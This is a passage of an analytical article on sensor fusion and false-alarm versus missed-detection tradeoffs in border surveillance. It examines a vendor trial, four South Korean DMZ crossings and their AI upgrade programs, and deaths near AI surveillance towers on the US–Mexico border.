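The combined system used the higher of the two sensors' scores, so either sensor could raise an alarm by itself. In the two-sensor example, a rule of this kind produced nearly 2,000 alerts a day. It worked here because the researchers also raised the threshold, from 0.693 for radar alone to 0.988 for the combination, so only a very high score could trigger an alarm. The combined system produced fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than radar alone.

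The researchers then smoothed the scores over time and required three consecutive windows above a new threshold before raising an alarm. This removed 10 more false alarms but added 18 misses. To an operator at the console, both changes would have looked like a drop in false alarms, first from 32 to 26 and then to 16.

After smoothing, 97 percent of the windows with an alarm contained a real intrusion, but that share would be much lower at a border, where intrusions are rare. If the same error rates applied to the 50 people and 10,000 harmless events in the example, about 14 percent of alarms would be real.

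### When sensors fail together

The two-sensor calculation multiplies the error rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent, and weather can affect several sensors at once. *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025), on a safety system for road works, lists fog, rain, snow and low light as conditions in which individual sensors may underperform. The project combined lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, in the hope that conditions that impair one would not impair another. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors are independent.

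Suppose both sensors in the example detect 95 percent of people on clear days and 45 percent in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. Each sensor's average detection rate is still 90 percent, the same as in its specification. In fog, both detect the same person only 0.45² = 20 percent of the time. If the system requires both sensors to agree, it misses about 40 of the 50 people on a foggy day. If a detection by either sensor is enough, it still misses about 15, compared with the half a person expected when the sensors' misses were assumed to be independent.

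If the false alarm rate stays the same, the operator of the agreement system gets about 145 alerts on a clear day and 110 on a foggy one, so the foggy day would look like a slightly quiet shift.

A disturbance that affects several sensors at once can also cause false alarms that requiring the sensors to agree does not filter out. The clearest measurements come from a heart-monitoring system in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (2026), which checks electrical signals against up to four sensors that register the heartbeat mechanically. When disturbances affected each of these sensors independently, the share of false signals that got through fell from 54.5 percent with one sensor to 27.7 percent with four. When a disturbance affected every sensor at once, about 97 percent got through, regardless of the number of sensors.

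The intrusion system from Vladu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they moved it, with its settings unchanged, to a room in another building. The false alarm rate rose from 5 to 22 percent for the radar, from 4 to 18 percent for the microphones, and from 4 to 16 percent for the sensors combined. Smoothing had reduced false alarms in the original room, but in the new one it increased them to 19 percent, because it removes brief disturbances and these were sustained. The detection rate also rose, from 85 to 92 percent before smoothing, so the move had the same effect as lowering the threshold.

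An operator would notice within a day if a room or a stretch of forest raised the scores, but probably not if it lowered them. The forest and railway studies give little idea of how often this happens, because Hubner and colleagues recorded only in clear weather without rain or wind, and Patino and colleagues did not break down their results by weather.

### The vendor's 77,000 signals

Companies that sell sensor fusion tend to advertise the reduction in alarms. *SpotterRF and Sensei Solutions Produce Breakthrough Intrusion Detection Solution* (Security Today, 2013) carries an announcement by a radar maker and a fusion software supplier about an eight-week trial of their combined product. All of its claims come from the vendors. They say that sensors produced more than 77,000 signals, or roughly 1,300 a day, which the software reduced to 973 alarms, fewer than 20 a day. They also say they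 reduced false alarms to zero.

An alarm counted as true if a person, a vehicle or an animal set it off. The announcement does not give the number set off by animals, so a great many of the 973 could be false alarms by a border agency's standards.

It contains nothing about misses. The companies do not report how many people entered the protected areas, whether anyone walked through them as a test, or whether anyone reviewed the alarms the software discarded. The method may cause misses because the software suppresses an alarm from one device when too few others back it up. This resembles the agreement rule that nearly doubled misses in the two-sensor example.

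Readers also cannot work out how many events the software discarded. A single truck might set off several sensors many times, so a large share of the 77,000 signals may belong to the 973 alarms. Suppose 50,000 signals do not belong to any alarm. If one in a thousand of those came from a person whom no alarm covered, the software suppressed 50 signals from real people, but it may also have suppressed none. The published figures fit both possibilities, and even a modest sample of the discarded signals would have helped to distinguish them.

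Twelve years later, the radar maker, now called Spotter Global, made a similar announcement. It promised at least 80 percent fewer false alarms from software that classifies both radar and video (Mortensen, 2025, *Spotter Global Releases the First and Only C2*). It also promised "the highest probability of detecting targets of interest" but did not give that probability. In the two-sensor example, an 80 percent cut would take false alarms from 1,000 a day to 200. Weighing the evidence of both sensors could achieve this while reducing misses from 5 to 3, but so could raising the threshold on a single sensor, with 15 misses.

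## South Korea's front line, 2020 to 2026: silent sensors and unheeded alarms

Vendors can advertise fewer false alarms without mentioning misses because people rarely find out about a miss. South Korea's border with the North is a partial exception. Crossings there are rare, and when the military fails to stop one, investigators review the recordings to determine what the equipment registered and how the soldiers responded. They examined four such crossings between July 2020 and January 2022, and found that border security had failed at a different point in each.

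The border runs through the Demilitarized Zone, a strip 248 kilometers long and 4 kilometers wide. Soldiers at general outposts (GOPs) along its southern edge monitor cameras and a fence with sensors that should raise an alarm if a person or an animal crosses it. *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, by the military correspondent Yang, reports that the suppliers' equipment for this "scientific surveillance system" failed its test evaluation, and that the military then relaxed the performance requirements because commanders at the time counted the installation as an achievement. Between September 2015 and August 2020, the system had 2,749 malfunctions and errors, about 1.5 a day.

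### Four crossings

On July 18, 2020, a man who had defected to South Korea returned to the North. Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment at the Time of Defection* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's top command, found that surveillance cameras had picked him up seven times, but the sentries took him for a log or other debris floating on the river. Earlier that night they had also seen the lights of his taxi and did not find them suspicious. It was too dark to keep watch with the naked eye, but the Joint Chiefs judged the equipment good enough for the conditions and blamed operator error. Yang's account mentions no alarm, so the system may have missed him too.

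The man's seven appearances were easier for the investigators to spot than for the sentries, because the investigators knew that he had crossed and roughly when. The sentries had to pick him out from everything else that floats down a river at night. If the sentries saw a thousand pieces of debris for every person in the water, one who always answered "It's a log" would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would miss every person.

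The count of seven may also be too low, because investigators found that 64 thermal-camera files were missing and unrecoverable. The Joint Chiefs said the files were lost by accident while storage was being reorganized.

In November 2020, a North Korean man crossed the fence in Goseong, a county on the east coast, without setting off the fence sensor, so the soldiers had no alert to assess. KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours*, which also covers this earlier crossing, reports that guards took 14 hours to detect him. The Joint Chiefs examined the sensor and presumed that a defective component had stopped it from raising an alarm. Yang reports in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* that nobody had inspected the system since its completion around 2015 or 2016. A seeded test, in which soldiers set off the sensors on each stretch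 of fence on a schedule, would probably have exposed the defect.

The crossing of February 16, 2021, is the best documented of the four. A North Korean man swam ashore at night, and military cameras picked him up ten times before he left their view. The table combines the times given in Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times (Summary)* with the alarms reported in The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021).

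| Time | Cameras | Appearances | Alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05 to about 1:38 a.m. | Coast | 5 | 2 | None |
| 4:12 to 4:14 a.m. | Fence | 3 | 0 | None |
| 4:16 to 4:18 a.m. | Inland guard post | 2 | Not reported | A guard spotted him and reported it |

The Joint Chiefs said that the soldiers on duty had failed to follow procedures, which is a fair description of what happened with the two alarms. But soldiers overlooked eight appearances of the man on screen, and if each alarm corresponded to one appearance, the system raised no alarm for the other six. In those six cases both the system and the soldiers missed him, and following the procedure for alarms would not have helped.

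The response was slow even after the guard spotted him. The report took 31 minutes to go out to the main departments and 34 to reach the division commander. Soldiers caught the man at 7:27 a.m., more than six hours after he came ashore.

On January 1, 2022, the system raised an alarm when cameras detected someone at the fence, and a team of six soldiers went to the area but found no trace of anyone (Associated Press, 2022). Officials then checked the recording, but they couldn't immediately find the person because the time on the video was wrong. Until they found the footage, they had no evidence to distinguish the alarm from a false one.

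A thermal camera later detected the same person. Officers at first assumed the person was a North Korean heading south, when the person was actually heading north. By the time they changed their minds and sent troops out again, it was too late to stop the crossing.

The assumption was understandable. About 34,000 North Koreans have come to the South since the late 1990s, and only about 30 went back in the ten years before this crossing. Few of the 34,000 came across the Demilitarized Zone, however, so these numbers overstate how likely a person seen there was to be heading south. The assumption led the officers to plan for the wrong event even though they had correctly detected a person.

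The Defense Ministry thought this was probably the man who had crossed in November 2020. If so, the fence system missed him on his way in and detected him on his way out, and soldiers did not catch him at the fence either time. He had struggled to settle in the South. The ministry asked North Korea to ensure the person's safety and got no reply. The failure, which politicians discussed in terms of security, may also have done the man serious harm.

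All four cases came to light because the military learned of the crossing in some other way or caught up with the person later. The true number of such crossings is therefore at least four, and these cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

### How far do false alarms explain the ignored ones?

Shortly before the first of these crossings, the Joint Chiefs measured how often the system at the front raised false alarms. Yang reports that from February to June 2020 each company outpost had one every 4 minutes and 30 seconds on average, which is 320 a day, or about 107 in an eight-hour shift. A bird landing or a strong wind could set one off.

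No outpost could send soldiers to check all of these alarms. If each alarm took a team of six half an hour, the outpost would need 40 soldiers out at any given time. Somebody at a screen therefore has to dismiss nearly all the alarms, and will nearly always be right to do so. If one person a year crossed near a given outpost, which is probably a large overestimate, and the system detected that person, roughly one alarm in 117,000 would be real.

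The measurement may be too high. Yang writes that the Joint Chiefs did the study to justify buying a new system, so they had a reason to want a bad result. But even with a tenth as many false alarms, only about one alarm in 12,000 would be real on the same assumption, and a soldier would hardly notice the difference.

KPBS, citing the Yonhap news agency, reports officials' explanations for why soldiers did not act on two alarms in February 2021. One soldier was adjusting the computerized surveillance system when an alarm went off, took it for an error and ignored it. Another soldier missed the other alarm because of a work phone call. These reasons are more specific than the general explanation that soldiers ignored the alarms because they had heard so many false ones.

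The first reason fits the false alarm explanation fairly well. A soldier adjusting a system has good grounds to think the adjustment set off the alarm, and months of false alarms would make that even easier to believe. But a soldier who had never heard a false alarm might have made the same mistake that night.

The phone call is a weaker fit, because that soldier apparently didn't judge the alarm at all. False alarms could still have played a part, since a person who rarely hears an alarm is likely to put the phone down when one sounds. At the rate measured in 2020, this would be hopeless. If alarms arrive at random, with an average of one every 4.5 minutes, the chance of at least one during a five-minute call is

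1 − *e*^(−5/4.5) ≈ 67 percent.

Soldiers at such a post would have to interrupt two out of three five-minute calls, or get used to letting alarms wait.

A more basic problem with applying the 2020 figure here is that it describes the system at company outposts on the land border, whereas the two alarms came from coastal cameras. The press accounts of the investigation give no false alarm rate for those cameras. They also leave out the number of alarms the soldiers had already dealt with that night and the share they normally checked, which would be the most useful evidence.

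The two ignored alarms are weak evidence that soldiers routinely ignored alarms. If soldiers normally acted on 90 percent of alarms and the two failures were independent, the chance that both would go unanswered was 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if they normally acted on half. But investigators studied this night because things had gone wrong, so an unlucky combination is more likely here than on a night picked at random.

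In the crossing of January 2022, however, six soldiers went out to check an alarm, even though the army had not yet installed new software to reduce false alarms. This was a single case, and the soldiers may have been unusually alert after the embarrassment of the previous February, but people at the front had evidently not stopped responding altogether.

False alarms therefore seem likely to have contributed to the first alarm being ignored, and may have contributed to the second being ignored. Laboratory experiments can measure this effect better, because researchers can vary the number of false alarms and hold everything else constant. Without false alarms, soldiers might have found the man about three hours earlier. But false alarms do not explain why the system raised no alarm for six of his appearances, or why the fence sensor raised none in November 2020.

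### Discipline after the failures

The military responded to the July 2020 crossing by punishing people, mostly senior ones. Yang reports that it dismissed the commander of the Marine Corps' 2nd Division, gave severe warnings to the head of the Marine Corps and the commander of the army's Capital Corps, and referred other personnel to a disciplinary committee. After the crossing in February 2021, the Joint Chiefs promised to tighten discipline and improve the surveillance system. Yang was skeptical because the measures largely repeated those the military had announced after earlier crossings.

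Discipline can make soldiers follow procedures and give commanders a reason to care whether they do. It works best against errors that leave evidence, such as an image on a recording or an alarm in a log. When a fence sensor gave no alarm in November 2020, the operators at the console made no such error. If anyone was at fault, it was whoever should have arranged inspections, and that person may have left the post years earlier and held several others since.

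Punishment also gives guards a reason to keep quiet about missed detections if an admission could end their careers. A guard who realizes ten minutes later that a figure on the screen was probably a person is one of the few sources from whom an army can learn about a miss. Nothing in the accounts of these four cases suggests that any guard kept quiet, but an army that relies on discipline needs another way of finding misses.

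### The AI upgrade in the 22nd Division

The military also tried to reduce false alarms through software. In 2022 the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which buys the military's equipment, began an upgrade for the outposts and coastal units of the 22nd Division, which had failed to stop the swimmer. The Korea Times' *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology* describes a system that uses image analysis to detect humans and animals, with thermal and short-wave infrared cameras for bad weather. DAPA expected it to ease the troops' work by minimizing false alarms.

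S-1, a security company that had been one of the original system's suppliers, won the contract in November 2023. It finished the work in December 2024, and DAPA switched the system on at a ceremony on January 3, 2025. Choi's (2026) overview of AI in the South Korean military lists the division among the front-line units that use AI to analyze surveillance footage.

Defensemirror.com's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) lists false alarms and the declining detection performance of aging equipment as weaknesses the upgrade was supposed to fix. New cameras may well have reduced missed detections, but the image analysis could have increased them if it sometimes mistakes a person for an animal. Only detection rates measured before and after the upgrade would show which effect was larger. Neither DAPA nor the army appears to have published such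 rates, or a false alarm rate for the upgraded system in 2025 or 2026.

Understanding what the software does would also help the soldiers at the screens. Unless they know what it filters out, they cannot judge how much to rely on the absence of an alarm. In 2021, when the military was already promoting an AI system for this division, an official told Yang that no local officer understood what kind of equipment it was or how it worked. That was well before the present system was installed, and training may have improved since.

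### A false alarm test that leaves out animals

DAPA planned to use what it learned from the 22nd Division in a much larger program, worth 465.1 billion won, to replace nearly all of the surveillance system along the front. *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 '올스톱'* (전, 2026), in the Herald Business newspaper, gives the fullest recent account. Three companies reached the field tests in 2025, and all three failed. DAPA invited bids again in March 2026 and tested two companies, but both exceeded the limit on false alarms and failed.

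The limit is an average of five false alarms a month for every 500 meters of sensors. If sensors covered the whole 248-kilometer border, the limit would be about 2,480 false alarms a month, or 83 a day. In 2020, a single company outpost had 320 a day. The military therefore seems to have asked for a very large improvement.

The two figures measure different things, however. The 2020 figure included alarms set off by birds and wind. In the new tests, DAPA classes an alarm set off by an animal, wind or rain as an "unnecessary alarm" rather than a false one, and does not count it against the bidder. It reasons that the system has correctly sensed something in its surroundings, so only alarms from a malfunction are false. A system could therefore meet the new limit and still interrupt soldiers every few minutes.

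It makes some sense to separate malfunctions from alarms set off by animals, because an engineer would fix them differently. But the soldier has to check the alarm either way, and a few hundred deer probably affect trust about as much as a few hundred malfunctions. Excluding animal alarms is especially odd in this program, because the military wanted AI to tell people from animals. The vendor trial with 77,000 signals used an even more generous definition, counting alarms set off by animals as true.

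As the Herald Business report points out, the bidders failed even though they did not have to filter out animals and wind. DAPA is now reconsidering whether the requirements or the test conditions are too strict. The National Assembly's defense committee takes nearly the opposite view and wants requirements that match conditions in the field. The tests ran only from June to November, so they did not cover winter, although two of the four crossings took place in January and February.

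Both positions concern alarms that went off. The only figures publicly reported for the 2025 and 2026 tests are for the false alarm limit, which both bidders exceeded in 2026. The bidders' actual false alarm counts, their detection rates and the number of people they missed are not public. The EU's AI Act would not require a European army to publish them either, since it excludes military systems. The requirements presumably include a detection standard, but without results an outsider cannot tell whether a bidder that comes back with fewer false alarms has built a better system or just raised the alarm threshold.

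On November 16, 2026, the committee voted to cut the program's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5.1 billion, which would make it difficult to start the main work that year. The proposal then went to the budget committee, and the full Assembly passed the national budget on December 2, according to 박 (2026), in *KF-21 무장·아파치 성능개량 추가 예산 무산…72조 국방비의 명암*.

A smaller project addresses missed detections more directly. In October 2026 the company Intellivix won a DAPA contract worth 6.2 billion won to develop an "AI guard" for the front line. 이데일리's *500m 밖도 잡는다”…인텔리빅스, 방사청 62억원 수주 ‘AI 경계병’ 개발* (2026) says the system is meant to support the guards' judgment by finding people and vehicles 500 meters away in snow, rain or fog, including signs that a human would easily overlook. The company has yet to build it.

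The Defense Ministry's plans for the front depend on such systems working. In April 2026 the defense minister said that AI-based surveillance would reduce the number of guards there from about 22,000 to about 6,000. Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* suggests that the military lacks the computers for this, since it has around 500 of the 50,000 specialized processors it estimates it needs for AI.

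Even with enough computers, each remaining guard would have to handle 3.7 times as many alarms if the total stayed the same. That total, including alarms caused by deer and wind, would have to fall by 73 percent to keep each guard's workload at its current level. A system could achieve that and still miss people, and far fewer guards would be left to notice them. In February 2021, a guard watching a camera finally spotted the man after two ignored alarms and six appearances that triggered no alarm.

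## AI surveillance towers on the US border and the deaths within their range

South Korea's military could reconstruct its four border failures because such events are rare enough for investigators to review the recordings after each one. Far more people cross the US border with Mexico, and Border Patrol has no process for checking whether its towers should have spotted the people who die on the way. Reporters O'Donnell and Guo (2026) tried to do part of this work for MIT Technology Review. In *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, they counted more than 1,050 people who died within range of a surveillance tower between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died near the newest kind of tower, which uses software to keep watch.

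### What the tower does on its own

Early versions of the "virtual wall" relied largely on operators monitoring cameras, until companies such as Anduril, a defense technology firm, won contracts by promising to automate the job (The Intercept, 2023). Some monitoring was still manual in September 2022, when agents steered a camera by remote control toward a group that had tripped a motion sensor, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*.

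An autonomous tower detects movement, classifies what its camera shows as a person, a vehicle or an animal, tracks it and alerts Border Patrol on its own. These towers use Anduril's Lattice software, according to Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border*.

Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023) reports that images go to Border Patrol staff, who can send agents to the spot. Staff have to judge whether a picture shows a smuggler, a rancher or someone who needs water, and how urgent the situation is. The software's three classes help little with that, because it applies the same label, "person," to someone walking briskly and someone dying of heat.

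CBP's 2024 briefing for contractors showed that the agency wants operators to check the system only occasionally. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials call this kind of technology a "force multiplier," a term officials also used for the unfiltered sensor network of 2005. The claim is more plausible now because software that recognizes cattle spares people from looking at them. But using fewer staff is safe only if the towers rarely miss people, and CBP does not appear to have published a detection rate.

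### 803 towers and the staff behind them

According to GAO's June 2026 assessment, CBP has 803 towers in the field and expects to have about 2,300 by March 2034. (The assessment gives the current number as 830 in one place, but only 803 plus the 1,497 additional towers equals the total.) Officials told GAO that the new towers would be long-range and autonomous, for use in coastal and maritime areas. CBP also plans to add autonomous functions to existing towers, and expects about $1 billion from the 2025 budget law for both purposes.

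The program has three key performance requirements: detection, availability (the share of time a tower works) and data transmission. The existing towers have met all three, but testing for future deployments has not begun. GAO gives no figures for any of the requirements. None of them covers what happens after data reaches the control room, so the program can meet all three even if nobody acts on the alerts.

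Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people walk through the area that a tower covers. The tower works 90 percent of the time, detects 95 percent of people when it works, and gets 98 percent of its alerts to the control room. Then

100 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 84

people cause an alert that an operator could see. If agents reach 70 percent of those in time, they find about 59 people. Each component looks respectable, and 41 people walk on without meeting anyone. Of those 41, the system never raised an alert for about 14, a further two were lost in transmission, and agents failed to reach 25.

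CBP had a separate sensor fusion program, the Common Operating Picture, which was supposed to combine data from all of Border Patrol's sensors and classify detections as potential threats. It received no funding in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and officials told GAO it was effectively on pause. DHS has since renamed it and made it a project within the tower program. GAO reports that testing of its four performance requirements had not begun.

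In the meantime, some of the autonomous towers use Lattice to combine data from separate systems. CBP officials were optimistic that this would be enough until DHS decided what to do about its own program. It may well work, but GAO's account includes no test results for Lattice in this role. The forest-border trial showed that combining data can remove most false alarms but also add missed detections, so a useful test would have to measure both.

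GAO also found that the tower program had run since 2022 without a department-approved baseline for cost, schedule and performance. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its major purchases, and in May 2026 it re-established at least part of that office.

Law Enforcement Information Systems Specialists watch the surveillance feeds. GAO's February 2026 review of the northern border found that CBP deployed more surveillance technology there between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, while the staffing rate for these specialists fell and stayed below its target. Over the same period, the number of agents also fell and apprehensions in the region more than tripled.

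DHS agreed with GAO that it needed a plan to fill the specialist positions. In July 2026, DHS reported that it was working on incentives for recruits and for specialists who agree to stay, and that it expected to finish in January 2027. When GAO asked for documents on these incentives, CBP had nothing more to provide.

These findings concern the Canadian border, but O'Donnell and Guo studied deaths on the Mexican border, so the findings can't explain any of those deaths. They do show that CBP can add equipment for five years without adding the people to watch it. Going from 803 towers to 2,300 would nearly triple the number of alerts if each tower produced as many as now. Coastal towers may produce fewer, and better software may filter out more, but CBP has not yet shown that it can fill its existing specialist jobs.

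### How reporters mapped the deaths

MIT Technology Review's *How we made the first comprehensive map of deaths* (2026) describes how reporters worked for 15 months to find out where people had died, where the towers stood, and whether each tower was already there when the deaths occurred.

The reporters combined existing databases of deaths with new records. They took more than 1,700 cases in Arizona from Humane Borders and nearly 1,000 in California, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Texas from No More Deaths, both humanitarian groups. The rest of Texas was the main gap, because the state leaves death investigations to its counties and has no initiative to put the records online. The reporters asked sheriffs in 17 counties for records and got usable ones from 14, which added more than 1,500 cases. After they dropped deaths without a specific enough location, nearly 4,000 remained.

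They started with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's map of about 600 towers, kept only three main types, and checked each position against satellite imagery. They then spent months looking through older images to find out when hundreds of the towers had first appeared. To estimate when people had died, they worked with Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, to develop a framework for turning descriptions of bodies and scenes into rough dates. They used the shape of the terrain to estimate whether a tower could have had a line of sight to each scene.

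About a quarter of the deaths occurred within the advertised range of a tower. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range, so the deaths were not concentrated around a few towers. O'Donnell and Guo found such deaths near towers built by Anduril, Elbit Systems and General Dynamics, and concluded that most did not occur in blind spots.

The smaller number of deaths near Anduril's towers does not show that they work better, because they have only stood there since 2021, while the count for the older types goes back to 2015. A fair comparison would need the number of people who walked past each type of tower and the number of months each tower had been running.

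The total of 1,050 probably undercounts deaths near towers. Government records suggest that about 800 towers exist, so the map is missing roughly 200. Some of those may be on the Canadian border, which GAO's figure of 803 includes. Three Texas counties also supplied no usable records. Using CBP's figures would have made the undercount larger, since No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Map and Database* (2025) documents 20 to 40 percent more deaths than CBP does, depending on the sector.

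As a count of people whom the towers missed, the same total could be far too high.

### A death 360 feet from a tower

José Morales Bernal crossed into southern New Mexico on April 8, 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He walked through the desert that morning within range of three Anduril towers. O'Donnell and Guo report that landfill employees spotted him before Border Patrol did. His body lay 360 feet from the closest tower, and he had died of environmental exposure, according to an autopsy.

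Some innocent explanations don't fit this case. The towers were already standing when he crossed. He was well inside their advertised range, and at 360 feet only something close by could have blocked a camera's view. Death from exposure usually takes hours, so a prompt alert would probably have given agents some time to reach him.

The three towers are more likely to have missed the man because of a single shared failure than because of three separate errors. If each tower misses one person in ten and the errors are independent, all three will miss the same person once in a thousand times. The towers come from the same company and presumably run much the same software, so whatever led one to misclassify him could have led the others to do so too. A shared fault in power or communications could also have been the cause.

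The single failure could also have occurred in the control room. Alerts from neighboring towers probably go to the same few people, and if those people are busy, a second and third alert about the same man may not help him. If staff fail to respond to one alerted person in ten, and each tower also misses one person in ten, a failure to respond is a hundred times as likely as three independent misses. The calculation doesn't show whether unanswered alerts or a software error shared by all three towers is the more likely cause, because nobody outside CBP and Anduril knows how common either one is.

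What CBP would have to fix depends on whether the software labeled Morales Bernal as an animal or three alerts went unanswered. More agents would not have saved him if the software mislabeled him. If the alerts went unanswered, the towers worked, and better image recognition would have sent the same alerts to the same busy people.

### What else can put a body within range

O'Donnell and Guo's interviews support both possibilities. Current and former agents and officials told them algorithms had misclassified groups of people as cattle and towers had failed to capture crossings. Agents also said they were stretched too thin to respond to alerts.

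When the system mistakes people for cattle, it misses a crossing, and these misses are particularly serious because they involve groups. Suppose 90 people cross alone and another 90 cross in ten groups of nine. If the software mistakes one group for cattle and gets everything else right, it misses 1 percent of the crossings but 5 percent of the people.

Agents can only report the errors that somebody caught, for example by seeing the group on video or on the ground. Their accounts establish that the software makes this mistake, but not how often, or whether it is more common than the reverse mistake, in which the software flags cows and agents drive out to look at them.

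Unanswered alerts are a failure of response with a long history on this border. In 2005, staff never learned the cause of 62 percent of sensor alerts in the southwest sample. Filtering should have reduced the problem by cutting the number of alerts, but the agents' complaints suggest that it persists. Failing to reach a real alert today may, however, be different from failing to reach one set off by a train in 2005.

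The tower may also have been out of order. According to an internal memo NBC News obtained in October 2024, 30 percent of the older-style camera towers were broken. An official blamed outdated equipment and outstanding repairs, The San Diego Union-Tribune (2026) reports. Reason quotes the Border Patrol union's complaint that inoperable towers were causing "serious Officer Safety and Border Security concerns," and adds that it is hard to know how much security suffered because the towers are not assessed against any standard.

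A very rough calculation gives an idea of how many deaths such outages might account for. Around 940 of the 1,050 deaths were not among those near Anduril towers. If 30 percent of the older towers had been broken throughout the period, and working towers made no difference to who died, about 280 of the 940 would have occurred near a broken one. If a working tower halves the number of deaths around it, broken towers account for a larger share:

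0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent, or about 430 deaths.

The memo describes one moment, and the share was surely different in other years. CBP officials told GAO that spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment have made the older towers available more of the time since February 2025. Even so, outages could plausibly explain several hundred deaths, but would leave several hundred others unexplained.

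The agency can at least know when a tower is down, as it can with a dead ground sensor. An operator who has been told can then ask for a patrol instead of relying on the lack of alerts from that tower.

Terrain explains some of the remaining cases. In *She died at the San Diego border*, Perlmutter (2026) counted at least 138 cases in four years in which people's remains lay within range of a tower in the mountains east of San Diego. MIT Technology Review's terrain analysis estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the spots. In the other cases, up to 68, terrain would have blocked the camera's view even though the spot was within the tower's advertised range.

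The analysis covers only the place of death, though, and a person who died behind a ridge may have walked in plain view of a tower for an hour before that. Brush or trees can also block a tower's view where the terrain doesn't, and they were the main difficulty in the forest-border trial. The first error undercounts the people a tower could have seen and the second overcounts them, and there is no obvious way to tell which is larger.

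The dates are also uncertain. Satellite images can narrow a tower's installation to the period between two pictures, but not to a day. For a body that has lain in the desert for months, the estimated time of death may be off by more than that period. In an unknown number of cases, the tower may have gone up after the person died. Animals and floodwater can also move and scatter remains.

Surveillance did detect some of the people who died. In December 2021, a National Guard member operating an infrared camera near Sunland Park, New Mexico, saw the last person in a group climbing over the border barrier get stuck at the top and fall. The person died, according to Star-Telegram's *Migrant dies after falling off border wall near New Mexico, officials say*. In June 2022, a surveillance operator saw two people near the barrier in the same area, one of them lying on the ground. That person also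 died of injuries from a fall, according to the Star-Telegram. Operators saw both people, but on a map their deaths might look like failures of detection. They are not typical of the deaths in the investigation, since a fall can kill before anyone arrives, whereas heat and thirst usually leave more time.

### Why deaths cannot give a detection rate

Even if CBP confirmed that the towers had missed all 1,050 people who died, the count would not measure how often towers miss people. Those who die are very unrepresentative of those who cross, because agents who find someone in time usually prevent the death.

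Suppose 100,000 people walk through areas that towers cover, and agents intercept 95 percent of them. If 0.01 percent of the 95,000 people intercepted die, that is about 10 deaths. If 1 percent of the other 5,000 die, that is 50 deaths. Even with this high interception rate, about five out of six deaths would be among people whom agents did not intercept.

With the same death rates, an interception rate of 80 percent would produce about 208 deaths instead of 60. An interception rate of 95 percent would produce about as many if three and a half times as many people crossed. A rise in deaths near towers could therefore come from worse surveillance or from more crossings, and a map of remains isn't enough to determine which. The Border Patrol had the same problem in 2005, when it could not interpret a fall in apprehensions without knowing how many people had tried to cross.

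The towers may also affect where people walk. *Democrats' 'smart border' technology is not a 'humane' alternative to Trump's wall*, an article in The Hill by researchers who mapped human remains from before and after SBInet, argues that the expansion of surveillance contributed significantly to deaths. The researchers compared the locations of the remains with the towers' visual range and with a model of how hard different routes are to walk. If someone took a harder route to avoid a tower and died outside its range, the death would not be a missed detection or be counted among the 1,050, even though the tower had contributed to it.

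Towers also lead to rescues, which a count of deaths leaves out. Perlmutter cites a 2020 report by the research organization RAND, which found that the outcomes that would indicate success "are not directly observable." RAND thought the towers' likely deterrent effect outweighed any improvement in what agents could see. If so, a tower's main benefit for border security comes from people believing the software will detect them, whether or not it does. A tower that only deters is no help to someone who has run out of water. Rafael Hernández Larraenza, of the search group Desert Angels, told the reporters he believes some of the towers are "just adornment."

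The investigation supports the narrower conclusion that when someone dies of exposure in clear view of a working tower, something has usually failed between the sensor and the agent. O'Donnell and Guo found so many exposure deaths in clear view of so many towers that outages and dating errors are unlikely to explain them all. They have much less evidence on how often the software failed.

### What Anduril and the agency replied

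Anduril told the reporters that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. The second point is correct, as the two falls from the barrier show. But it only limits what the reporters could prove, and Anduril offered no evidence that its towers had detected Morales Bernal or anyone else on the list. If the towers did detect them, the company's defense implies that Border Patrol received alerts about people who then died.

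Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, replied that the autonomous towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. Beckham said the agency evaluates the technology on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. These criteria go further than the three requirements in GAO's assessment because they include the response. The results of these evaluations would be useful to know. MIT Technology Review reported that neither CBP nor Anduril substantively addressed its reporters' detailed questions. General Dynamics referred the reporters to CBP, and Elbit did not respond.

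The reporters also asked to visit. Border Patrol's local office in the Big Bend area of Texas approved the request in July 2026, and DHS headquarters then turned it down.

The manufacturers defer to CBP, and CBP describes how it evaluates the towers in general. Neither the companies nor the agency says whether CBP knew that any of these people were there.

### The records that would separate the explanations

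For almost every explanation, CBP or its contractors hold, or once held, a record that would confirm it or rule it out.

| What may have happened | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The tower was not there yet | Installation date, compared with the estimated time of death |
| The tower was out of order | Maintenance and outage log |
| Terrain or plants blocked the view | Camera position and a visit to the site |
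| The sensors registered nothing | Radar and video data with no trace of the person |
| The software took the person for an animal | Unalerted data, with the label the software assigned |
| An operator closed a real alert | Alert log, with the image and the operator's decision |
| Agents came too late or not at all | Dispatch record, with times |

The reporters could estimate installation dates and terrain from outside the agency, but they could not find out which alerts came in around the time of a death, because Border Patrol does not disclose this. A list of alert times, places and labels would be enough to separate the people the system missed from those it detected but nobody reached. It would not show why a tower had sent no alert; for that, an investigator would need the images the software discarded, which could show whether it had labeled a person as a cow.

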